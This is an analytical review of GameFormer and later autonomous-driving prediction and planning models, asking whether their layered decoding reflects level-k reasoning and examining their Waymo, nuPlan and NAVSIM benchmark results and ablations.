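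The proof shows that a flexible network can reason strategically in the part its designers labelled non-strategic, and nothing in GameFormer's training prevents this. But the proof is about payoff tables, so it doesn't establish what GameFormer's level-0 decoder has learned. The restricted network also did substantially worse with two or three levels of reasoning than with one, possibly because the extra levels overfitted the training data. Adding levels therefore doesn't always bring a model closer to how people think.

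### Drafts of one forecast

In level-k theory, a driver's behavior depends on their level. If level-0 drivers always go in the crossing game, level-1 drivers yield, level-2 drivers go, and higher levels continue to alternate.

GameFormer trains every decoding level to match the same recorded path, so a perfect network would give the same forecast at every level. The same happens in level-k theory when level-0 drivers already follow the priority rule. In practice, the levels differ because the early ones are less accurate, so the outputs of levels 0 to 4 are better understood as successive refinements of one forecast than as five kinds of driver.

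GameFormer takes everyone's final forecast from the last level, so a turning car's final plan responds to the oncoming car's forecast from the level before, and vice versa. A population of level-k drivers, by contrast, contains a mixture of levels, which matters because two drivers at the same level would both yield or both go.

GameFormer revises everybody's plan for a fixed number of rounds and uses the last one. This is closer to iterated best response, in which players repeatedly respond to one another's latest actions, than to level-k reasoning. With exact best responses, two cars in conflict would alternate between two bad outcomes, both going and both waiting. GameFormer avoids this mainly because its imitation term pulls each round towards a recorded scene, in which one car nearly always went and the other waited. The recordings supply the agreement about who goes first, much as the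 modeller does by making level-0 drivers follow the priority rule.

### No payoff for going first

Huang and colleagues write the objective in game-theoretic form, in which each road user's level-k policy minimises a loss, given the level-(k−1) policies of the others. But that loss contains the recorded path, which no driver could know in advance. Training minimises the loss by adjusting the network's weights. On the road, GameFormer produces the response in a single pass through its trained layers, without comparing the payoffs of waiting and turning as the Michigan drivers do.

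The repulsion term is the only part of the loss that makes one driver's outcome depend on another's, and it penalizes only closeness. If it were the whole payoff in the crossing game, both cars going would be worth −1 and the other three outcomes 0. Waiting would then never be worse than going, so a driver would have no reason ever to turn, and both drivers could wait forever without penalty.

Cars in GameFormer's forecasts turn because recorded drivers turned. Huang and colleagues say the imitation term in the loss stands in for other factors, such as traffic rules and driving styles. This term must also supply the value of getting across the junction, since no other term does. GameFormer has no weight on progress at any decoding level, so an engineer can't raise one to see how it would behave with a driver in a hurry.

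Other models do include an explicit reward or payoff. In *Driving is a Game*, each car has a fixed set of candidate paths, and every round of iterated best response re-weights them by a reward for progress, comfort and distance from other cars. *CHARMS* (2025) keeps explicit levels, and each simulated driver chooses the action with the highest expected payoff against drivers one level lower.

In tests where GameFormer controls the automated car from moment to moment, a separate planner refines the network's plan. It adjusts acceleration and steering to reduce penalties related to travel speed, comfort, distance from the route, red lights and collisions with the other cars' forecast paths. The planner treats those forecasts as fixed, which restores some of the one-way influence that Huang and colleagues had criticised in earlier systems, although the forecasts already take account of the automated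 car's earlier draft plans.

### Whose level is it?

In level-k theory, a reasoning level describes a person, and Li and colleagues' planner tries to estimate it from how the other driver moves. GameFormer instead has a fixed number of decoding levels, which the engineer chooses before training, and does not estimate any driver's level. Huang and colleagues used six levels above level 0 to forecast pairs of road users, four for their main planning tests, and two in a compact version for the nuPlan planning benchmark, to save computing time.

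Huang and colleagues nevertheless connect the two kinds of level. They found that four decoding levels worked best in one planning test, and suggest this is because people can reason only to a limited depth. But in laboratory experiments, most people who reason about others take only one or two steps. The number four also isn't stable, since other versions of the model use different settings. A limit on useful layers could equally come from the amount of training data or the difficulty of training a deeper network.

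A later model, *Trajectory Entropy* (2025), gives road users different depths within GameFormer's framework. It sets each one's depth by how concentrated its forecasts are, so a car whose future is already clear skips further levels. This depth is not the same as a driver's depth of reasoning, because a driver on an empty road is easy to forecast however deeply they can think.

### An architectural idea or a model of drivers

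*Learning-enabled Decision-making for Autonomous Driving* (Huang, 2023), the doctoral thesis that includes this work, claims that the model "aligns with the spirit of level-k game theory" because it considers agents' reasoning levels and represents their interactions explicitly. The conference paper makes a somewhat stronger claim, that the iterative games are meant to "better reflect the cognitive reasoning process".

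The claim is modest and reasonable if it is taken as one about architecture. Forecasts for several cars should fit together, and one way to make them fit is to draft a forecast for every car, feed all the drafts to the layers that produce the next ones, and repeat a few times. Level-k theory suggested this design, but the design can work even if the theory isn't true of people. It therefore doesn't matter how many people laboratory studies place at each level, or that levels don't stay constant from one game to another. Huang and colleagues tested the claim with an ablation that stops the drafts from passing between layers.

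GameFormer falls short as a model of drivers because it doesn't identify how many levels each driver reasons, and its output at each level doesn't describe a recognisable kind of driver. A researcher could take the turning car's path from level 1 and the oncoming car's from level 2, but this would combine an early draft of the prediction with a later one. In the Michigan simulators, by contrast, the same choice produces a cautious driver meeting an aggressive one.

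Accurate forecasts wouldn't settle the question either. In one example from the prediction version, the model forecasts that a car will creep forward before completing a left turn, whether the other vehicle speeds through first or gives way. Huang and colleagues say the car creeps forward to observe what the other will do. Recorded drivers at the Waterloo intersection also crept forward while they waited, so the forecast is realistic. But a network trained to copy paths would reproduce the creeping whether drivers do it to gather information, to signal, or out of impatience.

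Researchers could use the same kind of network to test level-k theory. ElementaryNet restricts its level-0 model, and they could likewise restrict the level-0 decoder, either by hiding the other road users' motion or by training it only on drivers who had nobody to give way to. Later levels would choose best responses under an explicit payoff that included getting across, and training would not pull them all towards the same path. The researchers could then find which level best matched each driver and check whether it also matched that driver's next encounter. Most recordings follow a driver through only one junction, so this test would probably need data from cars that record their own drivers over many trips.

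The choice of interpretation also affects safety. Tian and colleagues' level-2 drivers are useful test traffic because they can wrongly expect the other car to give way. GameFormer does not represent mistaken expectations about other drivers. It can forecast that both cars will go only if its training data contain enough similar cases, which are rare in recorded traffic. The repulsion term in the planning version makes such forecasts even rarer, although these are the forecasts an automated car about to turn left would most need.

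## What GameFormer's benchmark results and ablations show

Huang and colleagues tested GameFormer on two public benchmarks, then removed or changed its parts one at a time. The benchmark scores compare its forecasting and planning with those of competing models in 2023. The ablations are more relevant to level-k because they test whether the decoding levels behave as reasoning levels should.

### The two benchmarks

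The first benchmark is Waymo's interaction task. According to Waymo's *Interaction Prediction*, the official description, a predictor receives a map and one second of motion, and forecasts where two interacting road users will be over the next 8 seconds. It can submit up to six joint futures, each with a confidence score. Waymo uses several measures:

- **minADE** (minimum average displacement error) is the average distance in metres between the forecast and recorded positions of the two road users, for whichever of the six futures is closest to the recording.
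- **minFDE** is the same distance at the final moment only.
- **The miss rate** is the share of scenes in which no future ends close enough to the recording for both road users. After 8 seconds, a fast car's forecast must be within 3 metres sideways and 6 metres lengthwise.
- **mAP** (mean average precision) tests the confidence scores. Only one matching future counts as correct and all the others count as errors, so a predictor scores well by giving the right future the highest confidence. It runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better.
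- **The overlap rate** is how often, in the most confident future, one of the two road users hits the other or anything else.

minADE is a lenient measure of whether a network predicts who goes first. Suppose the turning car waited in the recording. A network that gives waiting a confidence of 1% and going 95% gets the same minADE as one that predicts the same paths with the two scores reversed, though a planner would act very differently on the two forecasts. mAP does distinguish them. The overlap rate would show how often both cars go in the network's preferred forecast, but Huang and colleagues don't report it.

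The second benchmark, nuPlan, tests planning. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) describes it as 1,282 hours of recorded driving from four cities, with over 70 types of scene. According to *CarPLAN* (2026), nuPlan's open-loop score depends on the distance between the planned path and the recorded one. In the closed-loop tests, a simulator carries out the plan. The other cars replay their recorded paths in the non-reactive version and follow the Intelligent Driver Model, the car-following formula that the Ankara group used as a baseline, in the reactive version. According to *Mosaic* (2026), the closed-loop score combines progress, comfort, speed and safety, and a serious failure such as an at-fault collision reduces the score for that scene to zero.

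### The 2023 scores and the field since

On the Waymo task, GameFormer had a minADE of 0.916 metres, against 0.918 for Motion Transformer (MTR), the best earlier model in the comparison. The 2-millimetre lead comes entirely from pairs that include a cyclist. For pairs of vehicles, MTR was slightly ahead, at 0.979 against 0.982. GameFormer had a clearer advantage in minFDE, at 1.94 metres against 2.06.

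GameFormer's six futures were about as close to the recordings as MTR's, but it was worse at predicting which of them would happen. Its mAP was 0.138, about a third lower than MTR's 0.204. Huang and colleagues attribute the low mAP to forecasting only six joint futures, whereas other models forecast many more and then merge them. A version that forecast 64 futures for each road user separately raised mAP to 0.192, but its minADE worsened to 0.972.

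Later results suggest that six joint futures are enough. *Parallel ModeSeq* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes the network that won Waymo's 2025 interaction challenge. This network also produces six joint futures directly, and scored a minADE of 0.771 and an mAP of 0.295. Its mAP is more than twice GameFormer's, though the comparison is approximate because Waymo changed some of its metrics in 2024. The training puts the six futures in order, rewards the first one that matches the recording, and penalises any wrong future whose confidence is too close to that of the correct one.

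Parallel ModeSeq refines its predictions through six successive decoding layers, much as GameFormer does through its levels, but it doesn't use level-k theory. It also lets the two cars' futures exchange information within each joint scene, so the future in which the turning car goes can draw on the one in which the oncoming car slows for it. GameFormer averages the oncoming car's futures before passing them on, which blurs that connection. Parallel ModeSeq's better scores may come more from the training method or a different scene encoder, though, since the report doesn't isolate their effects.

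According to Waymo's *Challenges* page, Waymo is holding no formal challenges in 2026 but is keeping the leaderboards open. *Mode-as-Sequence* (2026) extends the same approach and also uses layered refinement without reasoning levels.

On nuPlan, GameFormer came third of the five planners in the paper's table, with an overall score of 0.829, behind Hoplan (0.875) and Multi_path (0.848). In a more controlled comparison, DIPP, a rival prediction network, replaced GameFormer in the same planning system. The overall score fell to 0.795, and the score in the test with reactive traffic fell from 0.838 to 0.786. GameFormer's forecasts were evidently better than DIPP's for planning, although the two networks differ in more than their reasoning levels.

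The strongest planners of 2026 don't show that this kind of interaction modelling is necessary for a high nuPlan score. *ExecDiffuser* (Pei, Liang and colleagues, 2026) compares a learned planner of the same name with PDM-Closed, a rule-based planner from 2023. On Val14, the most widely used set of test scenes, PDM-Closed scores 92.1 out of 100 with reactive traffic, and ExecDiffuser scores 87.1. ExecDiffuser leads by 14 points on the non-reactive version of a harder set, Test14-hard, but that set consists of the scenes on which PDM-Closed did worst, which favours other planners.

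*RAD-LAD* (2026) found that many of these hard scenes become easy once a planner can change lanes and recover from leaving its route. Its planner with no learned parts scored 80.5 in the reactive version, close to the 82.2 that *MISTY* (2026) reports for a learned planner with a refinement step. GameFormer was tested on different scenes in 2023, so these scores can't be used to rank it against the newer planners.

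*Beyond Self-Play and Scale* notes that Val14 consists mostly of basic driving. The nuPlan extension interPlan is more relevant, with 80 scenes designed by hand to require interaction. Some of the cars in these scenes drive assertively and others conservatively. ExecDiffuser scored only 38 on interPlan, and the other two planners that Pei and colleagues ran scored 37 and 25.

### How many levels help

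Huang and colleagues varied the number of decoding levels in two planning tests and one prediction test. Planning error in the table is the average distance between the planned and recorded paths over 5 seconds. Success in closed-loop tests means finishing without a collision.

| Decoding levels above level 0 | Planning error, open loop (m) | Collisions, open loop | Success, closed loop | minADE, Waymo task (m) |
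|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.946 | 3.8% | 89.5% | 1.051 |
| 1 | 0.885 | 3.1% | 92.3% | 1.017 |
| 2 | 0.853 | 2.8% | 94.0% | – |
| 3 | 0.842 | 2.7% | 94.5% | 0.995 |
| 4 | 0.833 | 2.0% | 94.5% | – |
| 5 | 0.817 | 2.5% | – | – |
| 6 | 0.821 | 2.4% | – | 0.913 |
| 8 | – | – | – | 0.984 |

Some refinement clearly helps, but the best number of levels depends on the test. Collisions in open-loop planning are lowest at four levels, and planning error is lowest at five. Success in closed-loop driving stops improving after two or three levels. Prediction is best at six levels and worse at eight.

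This variation is hard to reconcile with Huang and colleagues' suggestion that the best depth reflects how far people reason. All three tests use drivers from the same Waymo dataset, so if the drivers' reasoning determined the best depth, it should be the same in each test. The paper attributes the decline in prediction performance after six levels to unstable training and overfitting, which would explain the planning result equally well. The closed-loop plateau agrees with laboratory estimates of one or two steps, but probably by coincidence. Huang and colleagues recommend two levels for closed-loop planning because each extra level adds about 12 milliseconds of computing time for little benefit.

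The error curve also differs from what level-k predicts. If the levels alternated between going and yielding, as they can in the crossing game, the forecasts should alternately get better and worse. GameFormer's errors instead mostly shrink with each level and then plateau.

The differences between neighbouring depths are also small. The planning tests used 400 scenes, so the rise in collisions from four levels to five is about two scenes. Huang and colleagues report no repeated training runs for the depth tests. In *STEP*, a framework for comparing predictors, Schumann, Mészáros and colleagues (2025) trained four other networks on nine different splits of the Argoverse 2 data. One network looked best at joint prediction on the standard split but was sometimes worse than the others on other splits. The claim that four levels are better than five would need a similar check.

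### What the ablations imply about levels

The table shows the open-loop planning ablations. Each changed version has four levels above level 0, like the full model. The last two rows repeat the shallow models for comparison.

| Version | Planning error (m) | Collisions |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.833 | 2.0% |
| No predicted futures from the previous level | 0.921 | 3.0% |
| No self-attention between the road users' futures | 0.867 | 2.3% |
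| No repulsion term in training | 0.842 | 4.2% |
| One decoder shared by all levels | 0.920 | 3.8% |
| Training loss on the last level only | 0.958 | 3.5% |
| Level 0 only | 0.946 | 3.8% |
| One level above level 0 | 0.885 | 3.1% |

The paper's best evidence that passing predicted futures between layers works comes from removing them. Without them, the four layers after level 0 lower the planning error by only 2.5 centimetres, compared with 11 in the full model. On the Waymo task, removing them raises minADE from 0.913 to 0.986, which undoes about half of the improvement from adding layers.

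The ablation, as the paper describes it, seems to remove both a car's own draft from its queries and the other cars' drafts from the description of the scene. Some of the lost accuracy may therefore come from the model no longer refining a car's own path, so the result isn't quite evidence that each car's forecast improves by responding to the others. An ablation that hid only the other cars' drafts would separate the two effects.

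More surprisingly, removing the repulsion term, which penalises plans that come close to other cars' predicted positions, raised the collision rate from 2.0% to 4.2%, slightly above the 3.8% for level 0 alone. In this test, four rounds of exchanging drafts reduced collisions only when training also penalised closeness. With the repulsion term but no drafts, the rate was 3.0%. Once the model is trained to keep its distance, the drafts seem to help it avoid other cars mainly by providing their likely positions.

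Sharing one decoder across the levels tests the theory more directly than the other ablations. In a level-k model, every level above 0 repeats the same step, a best response to the level below. If GameFormer's layers had learned to compute a best response, one layer applied four times should work about as well as four separate layers.

Sharing one decoder across levels raised the planning error from 0.833 to 0.920 and nearly doubled the collisions. Having fewer weights to train does not by itself explain this, because the model with a single level above level 0 has the same number of decoder weights but applies them only once, and its error was lower, at 0.885.

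The most likely reason is that the layers do different jobs. An early layer corrects rough predictions and a late one makes small adjustments to good ones, so a single set of weights has to compromise between the two jobs. Huang and colleagues similarly say that separate layers can capture different levels of relationships, and they present this as support for modelling interaction as a hierarchy. The result supports a hierarchy of refinements, but it counts against the idea that the layers repeat one kind of reasoning. However, networks that reuse the same weights can also be hard to train, and the paper tried only one such design.

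The version of GameFormer trained with a loss on only its last level did worse than level 0 alone, so the intermediate forecasts also need to be accurate. Other layered predictors have the same requirement. For example, *Mode-as-Sequence* also applies its training loss at every layer.

### What replayed traffic can't show

The open-loop collision rates compare the network's plan with the paths that the other cars actually took. A plan to turn in front of an oncoming car counts as a collision if the recorded car went first, but a plan to wait collides with nothing even if the recorded car slowed to let the turning car through. The measure therefore penalises going at the wrong time much more than waiting at the wrong time. The repulsion term might have scored well just by making the car timid, but it also lowered the planning error slightly, so it can't have made the plans much more hesitant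 than the recorded driving.

GameFormer's closed-loop tests on the Waymo scenes have a related problem. The network plans every tenth of a second and the simulator moves its car accordingly, while all other road users repeat their recorded movements. Huang and colleagues call the resulting success rate a lower bound on safety because real drivers, unlike replayed ones, could brake to avoid a crash. This reasoning holds when the planner and the recorded driver both go.

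Cars in the replay repeat their recorded motion, which isn't always how they would respond to the planner. Suppose the recorded Waymo car crept into the junction and the oncoming driver slowed in response. In the replay, the oncoming car slows at the same moment even if the planner has done nothing to cause it. The planner then turns through a gap that would not have existed on the road, and the test counts this as a success.

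The closed-loop scores also depend heavily on the refinement planner that runs after the network. GameFormer's raw plans succeeded 73% of the time, with a standard deviation of 6 points across three training runs, and DIPP's succeeded 68% of the time, with a similar spread. Adding the planner raised these figures to 94.5% and 92.2%, a gain of more than 20 points for each model, while going from level 0 to four levels added 5.

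Reactive traffic in nuPlan solves only part of the problem. Its cars follow the Intelligent Driver Model, so they brake for whatever is in front of them, but they don't predict who will go first or revise that prediction when the other car hesitates. A planner can do well against them by getting in front early enough.

A different weakness of average position error is that a forecast can be closer to the recording and still have the cars in the wrong order. Suppose a turning car passes the crossing point one second before an oncoming car, with both moving at 10 m/s. A forecast in which both cars are a second late is about 10 metres off for each car but has the right car going first. A forecast in which the turning car is 0.6 seconds late and the oncoming car 0.6 seconds early has the lower minADE, because it is only about 6 metres off for each car, but it reverses the order.

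The paper's evidence on negotiation at intersections is a few illustrated scenes. One is the left turn in which GameFormer forecasts that the car will creep forward. It shows that the network can represent the other vehicle either going first or giving way, but any predictor that produces several futures could include both. It doesn't show how often the more confident prediction was right. *GRID-Planner* (2026) also relies on illustrated intersection scenes, in which an earlier planner collides and its own does not.

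### Tests of who yields

A few studies have examined learned predictors as psychologists examine people, by checking whether specific behaviours appear in their output. In *Beyond RMSE*, Srinivasan, Lin and colleagues (2022) trained three predictors on the US 101 and I-80 highway recordings and looked at cars joining from a ramp. Among human drivers, the car that would reach the merge point clearly earlier went first. All three predictors reproduced this pattern almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.99, even though one of them forecasts each car without looking at any other. A predictor can therefore get the order right in most merges without representing the other driver.

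The predictors did worse on courtesy lane changes. On US 101, drivers were more likely to change lanes when a merging car was due to arrive within a second of them, and none of the three predictors reproduced this. The predictor with the smallest position error after five seconds (4.5 metres, against 5.6 and 6.2 for the others) predicted the fewest of these lane changes. All three also left too little space between cars.

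None of the three is a level-k model. IPBT comes closest. It makes a first forecast for every car, checks the forecasts for collisions, and revises them over several levels. Its position errors were larger than those of the best predictor, but on I-80, in forecasts up to four seconds ahead, its rate of courtesy lane changes when two cars were in conflict was close to that of human drivers. One result on one road is weak evidence for revising forecasts in rounds, but courtesy lane changes are the right kind of behaviour to test.

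In *Using Models Based on Cognitive Theory to Predict Human Behavior in Traffic*, Schumann, Srinivasan and colleagues (2023) tested whether a psychological model could predict which gaps drivers accept. They adapted the model from Markkula and colleagues, in which simulated road users accumulate evidence and estimate each other's intentions. The data covered left turns and crossings in driving simulators, and entries to German roundabouts. They compared the model with the neural network Trajectron++ and with logistic regression, a basic statistical method.

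Most differences in how well the models predicted drivers' choices were not significant. The researchers then tested the models on the least intuitive choices, the smallest gaps that drivers accepted and the largest that they refused. The psychological model beat logistic regression in six of eight comparisons, but it never beat Trajectron++, which won two of the same eight.

They also compared two versions of their model. In one, the driver with right of way reasons and reacts as the other driver does, and in the other, that driver keeps a constant speed. The interactive version was significantly better in 7% of the 88 comparisons on ordinary test data and worse in 2%. On the unintuitive choices, it was better in 7% and worse in 22%. Modelling both drivers' reasoning therefore brought almost no benefit here. But one driver had right of way in every encounter and would often have had little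 reason to react.

STEP includes a similar test for newer networks. Schumann and colleagues took scenes from German roundabouts in which an entering driver either yields to a car already inside or goes first. They measured AUC, the probability that a predictor scores an accepted gap higher than a refused one (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect). They also measured calibration error, the typical difference between the predicted probability of an event and how often it happens. The table shows the networks trained on the roundabout data.

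| Network | minADE (m) | AUC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wayformer | 1.36 | 0.974 | 0.50 |
| AutoBot | 1.65 | 0.986 | 0.42 |
| ADAPT | 1.74 | 0.990 | 0.42 |
| FJMP | 2.02 | 0.990 | 0.26 |

Ranking the four networks by position error gives nearly the reverse of ranking them by how well they predict yielding. Wayformer predicts position most accurately and is the only one of the four that forecasts each car separately. Schumann and colleagues suggest that FJMP does better on yielding because it forecasts the whole scene together. This is good evidence for joint prediction. It also means that GameFormer's minADE is little evidence of whether it would predict yielding well.

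All four networks rank gaps almost perfectly. Even when trained only on Argoverse 2, which comes mostly from the United States, they had AUCs between 0.966 and 0.984. Gap size probably explains most of this performance. Traffic engineers have long used a rule based on it. According to *Fast Long-Term Multi-Scenario Prediction for Maneuver Planning at Unsignalized Intersections* (2024), drivers on a side road tend to cross when the gap is longer than about 6 seconds and to merge when it is longer than about 4. A test of reasoning levels has to include that rule as a baseline and concentrate on gaps near the thresholds, where the rule fails.

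Neither gap-acceptance study tested a level-k model. STEP includes MTR but not GameFormer, and adding GameFormer would allow a direct test. GameFormer produces a forecast at every decoding level, so researchers could score how well each level predicts which driver yields. They could then see whether the later levels improve on level 0 in cases where either driver might yield, or only make the predicted paths more precise.

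They could also run such a test on GameFormer's training data. *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (2026) extracted 706 cases from the Waymo dataset of a human driver cutting in front of Waymo's automated car, and 3,172 of one human driver cutting in front of another. Drivers accepted different gaps in the two situations. Since GameFormer's planning version learns to plan from the path of Waymo's own car, its predictions of who gives way may partly reflect how people treat an automated car, and a test would have to score encounters with that car separately.

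## Later learned models that change or replace the hierarchy

The networks that followed GameFormer were also evaluated on benchmarks, and none of their papers directly tests who yields to whom. They change the hierarchy in different ways. Trajectory Entropy gives each car its own number of decoding levels, ReWAM moves the levels into a network that generates the future scene, and BIBeR drops levels and lets the cars respond to one another repeatedly. Several other strong predictors and planners have no levels, and comparing them with level-based models helps show what a hierarchy adds.

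### A different depth for each car

GameFormer passes every car through every decoding level. *Trajectory Entropy* adds a gate that stops revising a car's forecast once its future looks settled. To judge this, the researchers measure how widely the car's predicted futures spread:

$$E = \sum_t \frac{1}{s_t} \sum_{\text{pairs } i,j} c_i\, c_j\, d_{ij}^2$$

Here *d* is the distance between futures *i* and *j* at time *t*, *c* is the confidence in each future, and *s* is a measure of the car's speed. Dividing by *s* keeps fast cars from scoring higher just because they cover more road.

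Suppose the network predicts two futures for the oncoming car, carrying on and slowing down, which are 10 metres apart at some moment. If each has a confidence of 50%, the pair contributes 0.5 × 0.5 × 100 = 25 before the division by speed. If carrying on has a confidence of 95% and slowing down 5%, the pair contributes 4.75. The researchers derive the formula from signal processing, but if the confidences add up to 1, the inner sum is the variance of the car's predicted position.

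Before each decoding level above level 0, the gate compares each car's score with a hand-set threshold. If the score is lower, the gate passes the car's current forecast unchanged to all remaining levels. The other cars' forecasts continue to adapt.

In the crossing game, this can turn two equal drivers into a leader and a follower. If the network already gives a 95% probability that the oncoming car will carry on, the gate may freeze that forecast while the turning car's forecast keeps changing. This helps settle which car goes first, but the oncoming car's forecast can no longer change to slowing down if a later level predicts that the turning car will go.

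The table compares GameFormer with and without the gate, using the researchers' own figures.

| Test | GameFormer | With the gate |
|---|---|---|
| minADE, interacting pairs, Waymo (m) | 0.918 | 0.909 |
| Miss rate, nuPlan forecasts | 1.86% | 1.49% |
| Collisions, open-loop planning, Waymo | 4.39% | 2.65% |
| Success, closed-loop planning, Waymo | 82.25% | 87.25% |
| nuPlan score, random scenes, reactive traffic | 79.31 | 92.38 |
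| nuPlan score, hard scenes, reactive traffic | 68.83 | 77.88 |
| Computing time (ms) | 38.4 | 29.3 |

The paper reports improvements of up to 19.89% in prediction and 16.48% in planning. The prediction figure is the relative drop in miss rate on nuPlan, from 1.86% to 1.49%. However, an ablation in the same paper gives a miss rate of 8.98% with the same thresholds, so the 19.89% figure is hard to rely on. On Waymo's interacting pairs, the position error fell by only about 1%.

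The planning score rises from 79.31 for GameFormer to 92.38 for the gated version. The gated version chooses its final path using a scoring method from PDM-Closed, a rule-based planner that scores 91.64 on the same scenes by itself. The paper does not state whether GameFormer's 79.31 also used this method. If it didn't, the scoring method could account for much of the gain.

The fall in collisions also depends on the baseline. Huang and colleagues reported a collision rate of 2.0% for GameFormer with four levels above level 0, but the copy trained for *Trajectory Entropy* collided in 4.39% of scenes. The gate lowered the copy's rate, but not to the 2.0% originally reported.

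The paper also compares six pairs of thresholds on nuPlan's hard scenes, and its main results for those scenes combine the best scores of two different pairs. One pair scored 72.08 in non-reactive traffic and 75.64 in reactive traffic, and the other scored 71.21 and 77.88. All six pairs beat GameFormer in both kinds of traffic, but the size of the gain depends on the thresholds. A control that froze the same number of cars at random would show whether the gate picks the right cars or the network just does better with less revision.

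### Hard scenes and deep thinkers

The gate measures how uncertain the network is about a car's future, which is closer to the difficulty of the scene than to the driver's reasoning. A driver looking for a parking space may be hard to predict even if they aren't reasoning about anyone else. Conversely, a driver who works out that the next oncoming car won't stop may be easy to predict, because almost everyone waits in that situation. The paper describes the score as a measure of driving difficulty.

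They also found that the spread of GameFormer's forecasts shrinks from level to level, and say that this agrees with level-k theory. But the theory doesn't predict this. In the crossing game with level-0 drivers who always go, a level-4 driver is just as certain to go as a level-1 driver is to yield. One would expect the spread to shrink in a network that refines one forecast in several steps.

The closest human counterpart is Alaoui and Penta's theory that people think further when it is worth the effort. Drivers might think further in unclear encounters. Researchers could test this in a driving simulator by measuring whether people take longer to decide in encounters where the gate allows more levels.

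Rahmani and colleagues see reasoning depth as one of several settings that test engineers could use to build a particular kind of driver, such as a distracted one with a high tolerance for risk. For that purpose, depth has to be a trait of the driver that stays the same across scenes, but the gate's depth changes with every new forecast.

### Levels inside a generative driving model

*ReWAM* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) builds level-k into a world action model, a network that generates a representation of the future scene together with the car's own actions. A pretrained video branch turns four front-camera images and a written route instruction into a shared description of what will happen next. One action branch generates the automated car's path for the next 4 seconds, and another generates paths for up to ten other road users within 80 metres.

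Each action branch uses a stack of layers to turn random noise into a path. Each layer applies attention first among the moments of the path, then to the video description, and then to the other road users' paths from the previous decoding level. For example, if the automated car is turning left, its branch uses the oncoming car's level-1 path to produce the turning car's level-2 path, while the other branch uses the turning car's level-1 path to produce the oncoming car's level-2 path. The model updates all road users' paths at the same time.

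ReWAM's design is closer to level-k theory than GameFormer's. ReWAM generates a car's next path without using that car's earlier one, whereas GameFormer refines the earlier path. ReWAM also bases the new path on one definite path for each other car, while GameFormer uses a blend of six.

In other respects, the model by Ma and colleagues is no closer to level-k theory. Level 1 responds to level-0 actions, which they don't define, although every prediction in a level-k model depends on how level 0 is defined. They also train every level to reproduce the same recorded path, so the levels are again successive versions of one forecast.

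Ma and colleagues justify learning from recordings by assuming that each expert driver's behaviour is a best response to the behaviour of the others. This is the definition of a Nash equilibrium, the assumption that level-k was meant to replace. ReWAM does not calculate an equilibrium on the road, but it learns from drivers who are assumed to have already reached one.

The difference matters when drivers misjudge each other. Suppose two level-2 drivers both go, and both have to brake hard. In level-k theory, each made the best response to a mistaken belief. Under ReWAM's assumption, going was the best response to a car that was also going, and the network would learn it that way. The assumption would do the most harm in these encounters, which level-k is best suited to explain, but they are rare in recordings, so it may lower average scores only a little.

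### ReWAM's scores by level and by scene

Ma and colleagues tested ReWAM on NAVSIM, a planning benchmark built from nuPlan recordings. The benchmark's score, out of 100, combines collisions, staying on the road, time to collision, comfort and progress. ReWAM scored 90.03 with one level, 90.48 with two, 90.55 with three, and 90.64 with either four or five.

DriveLaW, the earlier model that Ma and colleagues extended, scores 89.1, so about 0.9 of ReWAM's 1.5-point lead was already present at level 1. Three quarters of the rest came with the second level. However, Ma and colleagues produced each deeper version by training the level-1 network further, so some of the gain may come from the extra training. Giving the level-1 network the same additional training would separate that effect from the effect of adding levels.

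They also sorted the test scenes by how strongly the recorded cars interacted.

| Interaction | Share of scenes | DriveLaW | ReWAM | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.5% | 88.40 | 89.92 | 1.52 |
| Weak | 15.2% | 89.76 | 90.89 | 1.13 |
| Medium | 15.2% | 91.73 | 92.33 | 0.60 |
| Strong | 10.6% | 90.50 | 92.43 | 1.93 |
| Critical | 4.6% | 84.13 | 88.72 | 4.59 |

The gain of 4.59 points in critical scenes is the best evidence in the paper that modelling responses helps. In those 553 scenes, ReWAM also had at-fault collisions in roughly 15 fewer scenes and made more progress, so it did not improve just by driving timidly.

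But the gain doesn't rise steadily with interaction, and it is smallest in the medium group. Weighted by the number of scenes, more than half of the overall gain comes from scenes with no interaction, where reasoning about other drivers should make little difference, so something else in ReWAM must also help. One candidate is that ReWAM receives the current states of other road users from the dataset's annotations, while a model using only camera images has to estimate them. ReWAM's lead over DiffusionDrive, a planner without levels, is slightly smaller in critical scenes (2.54 points) than in scenes with no interaction (2.86).

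Ma and colleagues don't report a version with the extra branch and annotations but without the exchange of paths between levels. They also don't compare one level with four in the critical scenes alone. Either test would show more about the hierarchy than ReWAM's overall score, which is only 0.2 points above that of ReWorld, a model without levels. NAVSIM replays the other cars' recorded motion, so they can't respond to ReWAM.

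### Levels that also change what drivers want

Some recent models keep explicit levels but redefine them. *CHARMS* simulates highway drivers only up to level 2, because Camerer and colleagues estimated that people take about 1.5 steps of reasoning on average. It uses reinforcement learning to train a level-1 driver among rule-following level-0 cars, and then eight kinds of level-2 driver among level-1 cars. Finally, it adjusts the drivers to match recordings from German highways.

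A level-2 driver in *CHARMS* also has a different reward from a level-1 driver. The level-2 reward takes into account whether the driver's actions let the cars behind accelerate, with a weight that ranges from competitive to altruistic. A difference in behavior between the two levels could therefore come from the drivers' rewards as easily as from how far they reason. *CHARMS* also borrows the Poisson distribution from the cognitive hierarchy model, but uses it to set how many drivers in its simulated traffic are competitive or altruistic, not how many steps they reason.

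*Hypergame-based Cognition Modeling and Intention Interpretation for Human-Driven Vehicles* (2025) covers traffic that mixes human drivers with automated cars that communicate. In a hypergame, players may have different ideas of what game they are playing. The model has several cognitive levels and limits how inaccurate a driver's idea of their own driving style can be. It too combines levels with an equilibrium, which it defines for hypergames.

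### Updating together and updating in turn

BIBeR, the planner in *Driving is a Game*, has no levels and uses iterated best response to approximate a Nash equilibrium. Whether this method converges depends on whether the cars update together or in turn. The table shows the crossing game under both update orders, starting with both drivers going. In the right-hand column, the turning driver updates first in each round.

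| Round | Both update together | They update in turn |
|---|---|---|
| Start | both go | both go |
| 1 | both yield | turning driver yields, oncoming driver goes |
| 2 | both go | no change |
| 3 | both yield | no change |

If both drivers simultaneously respond to each other's last action, they alternate forever between two bad outcomes, both going and both yielding. The levels alternate in the same way in a level-k model whose level-0 drivers always go. This is harmless in level-k theory, where each level describes different people, but a planner must settle on one plan.

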